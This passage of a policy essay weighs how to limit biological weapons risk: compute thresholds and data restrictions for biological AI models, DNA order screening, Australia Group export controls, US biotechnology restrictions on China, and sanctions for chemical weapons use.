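The United States briefly had a compute threshold for such models. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the figure for general models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from many kinds of organism, has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters, so by the rule of thumb given at the start it took

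6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9.3 × 10¹² ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is well over the threshold of 10²³ operations, while AlphaFold was under it. But a hundred H100 chips can do that many operations in about a month, and a cluster that small is very hard to find. Compute is also a poor measure of danger, because a small model trained on the wrong data might be riskier than a large one trained on plant data.

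Limiting the training data looks more promising. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and most users in medicine or agriculture lose little by this. Governments could make the same precaution a condition of grants and restrict the most hazardous new data to approved researchers. The measure is weaker when a developer publishes the weights, since others can train the model on the missing data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Safeguards could therefore become much more common, although many unprotected models are already in circulation.

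General chatbots are also a concern because, The Decoder reports, AI systems now do better than virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures. Answering questions is easier than doing the work, so this doesn't show how many more people could make a weapon. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that export controls can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently, and that controlling what people need to turn a model's output into harm matters more in the long run. In biology that includes DNA. Screening DNA orders works whatever model a customer has used, so it is a better use of resources than trying to restrict hundreds of small models.

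### Export lists and banned companies

The Australia Group coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, roughly as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for nuclear ones. Australia convened it in 1985, after UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons made partly with Western materials. Its 43 members include the European Union but not China or Russia. It has no treaty, but members agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens and dual-use equipment, from fermenters to some DNA synthesisers, and each requires export licences for them under its own laws. If one member has refused a sale, others are supposed to consult it before approving that sale.

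Iraq shows both the effect and the limits of such licensing. In the late 1980s it ordered large fermenters from a Swiss company, which couldn't get permission to export them. Iraq took smaller ones from a veterinary laboratory instead and produced anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War. The refusal probably reduced the scale of production but didn't stop the programme. The Australia Group had no common list of biological equipment at the time, so its later controls might have worked better. But fermenters are standard machines in the food and drug industries, and more countries outside the group now make them. Biological export controls most likely delay a state by months or a few years, and they hinder a small group that needs little equipment less.

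Recent American restrictions on biotechnology have mostly had purposes other than slowing dangerous research. The Commerce Department restricted exports to several units of the Chinese genetics company BGI in 2020 and 2023, citing repression in Xinjiang and the risk that genetic data would help the Chinese military. In January 2025 it began requiring licences to send China certain instruments that analyse cells and proteins in great detail. A December 2025 law bars federal agencies from doing business with "biotechnology companies of concern". *Synthetic DNA Sequences Targeted for Export Controls* reports that American legislators have also proposed requiring licences to send digital DNA sequences to China and Russia, and quotes Senator Tom Cotton on protecting American research from foreign adversaries.

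These measures show little sign of having slowed Chinese biotechnology. China's share of commercial clinical trials rose from 5% in 2013 to 18% in 2023, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*, though most of that growth came before the restrictions. China makes its own DNA sequencers, and in March 2025 it banned imports from Illumina, the American market leader. No foreign supplier is as essential to biology as ASML is to chipmaking. Mehta and Hopkins point out that the restrictions could even hurt screening, because American and Chinese companies that distrust each other are less likely to share warnings about a suspicious customer.

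### Sanctions for using the weapons

A 1991 American law requires the president to sanction any state that uses chemical or biological weapons. The first round stops aid, arms sales and exports of sensitive technology. A harsher second round follows within three months unless the state gives up such weapons and allows inspections. The European Union created its own chemical weapons sanctions in 2018, which target named people and organisations.

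Russia is the clearest test of whether sanctions deter the use of chemical weapons. The United States imposed a first round of sanctions in August 2018 over the Novichok attack in England, and a second a year later. It added more in 2021 over the 2020 poisoning of Alexei Navalny, and in 2024 it accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine. Syria also continued its chemical attacks after the United States had sanctioned it for them. In 2018, the United States imposed the same penalty on North Korea for murdering Kim Jong Un's half-brother with a nerve agent, when the country was already under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world.

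These governments expected to be punished anyway or thought the punishment worth bearing. The sanctions may have deterred others and kept some equipment from Syrian and Russian laboratories, but no public evidence shows that they slowed either country's ability to make nerve agents. A biological attack would be even harder to punish, because a government could plausibly call it a natural outbreak, and proving otherwise might take months.
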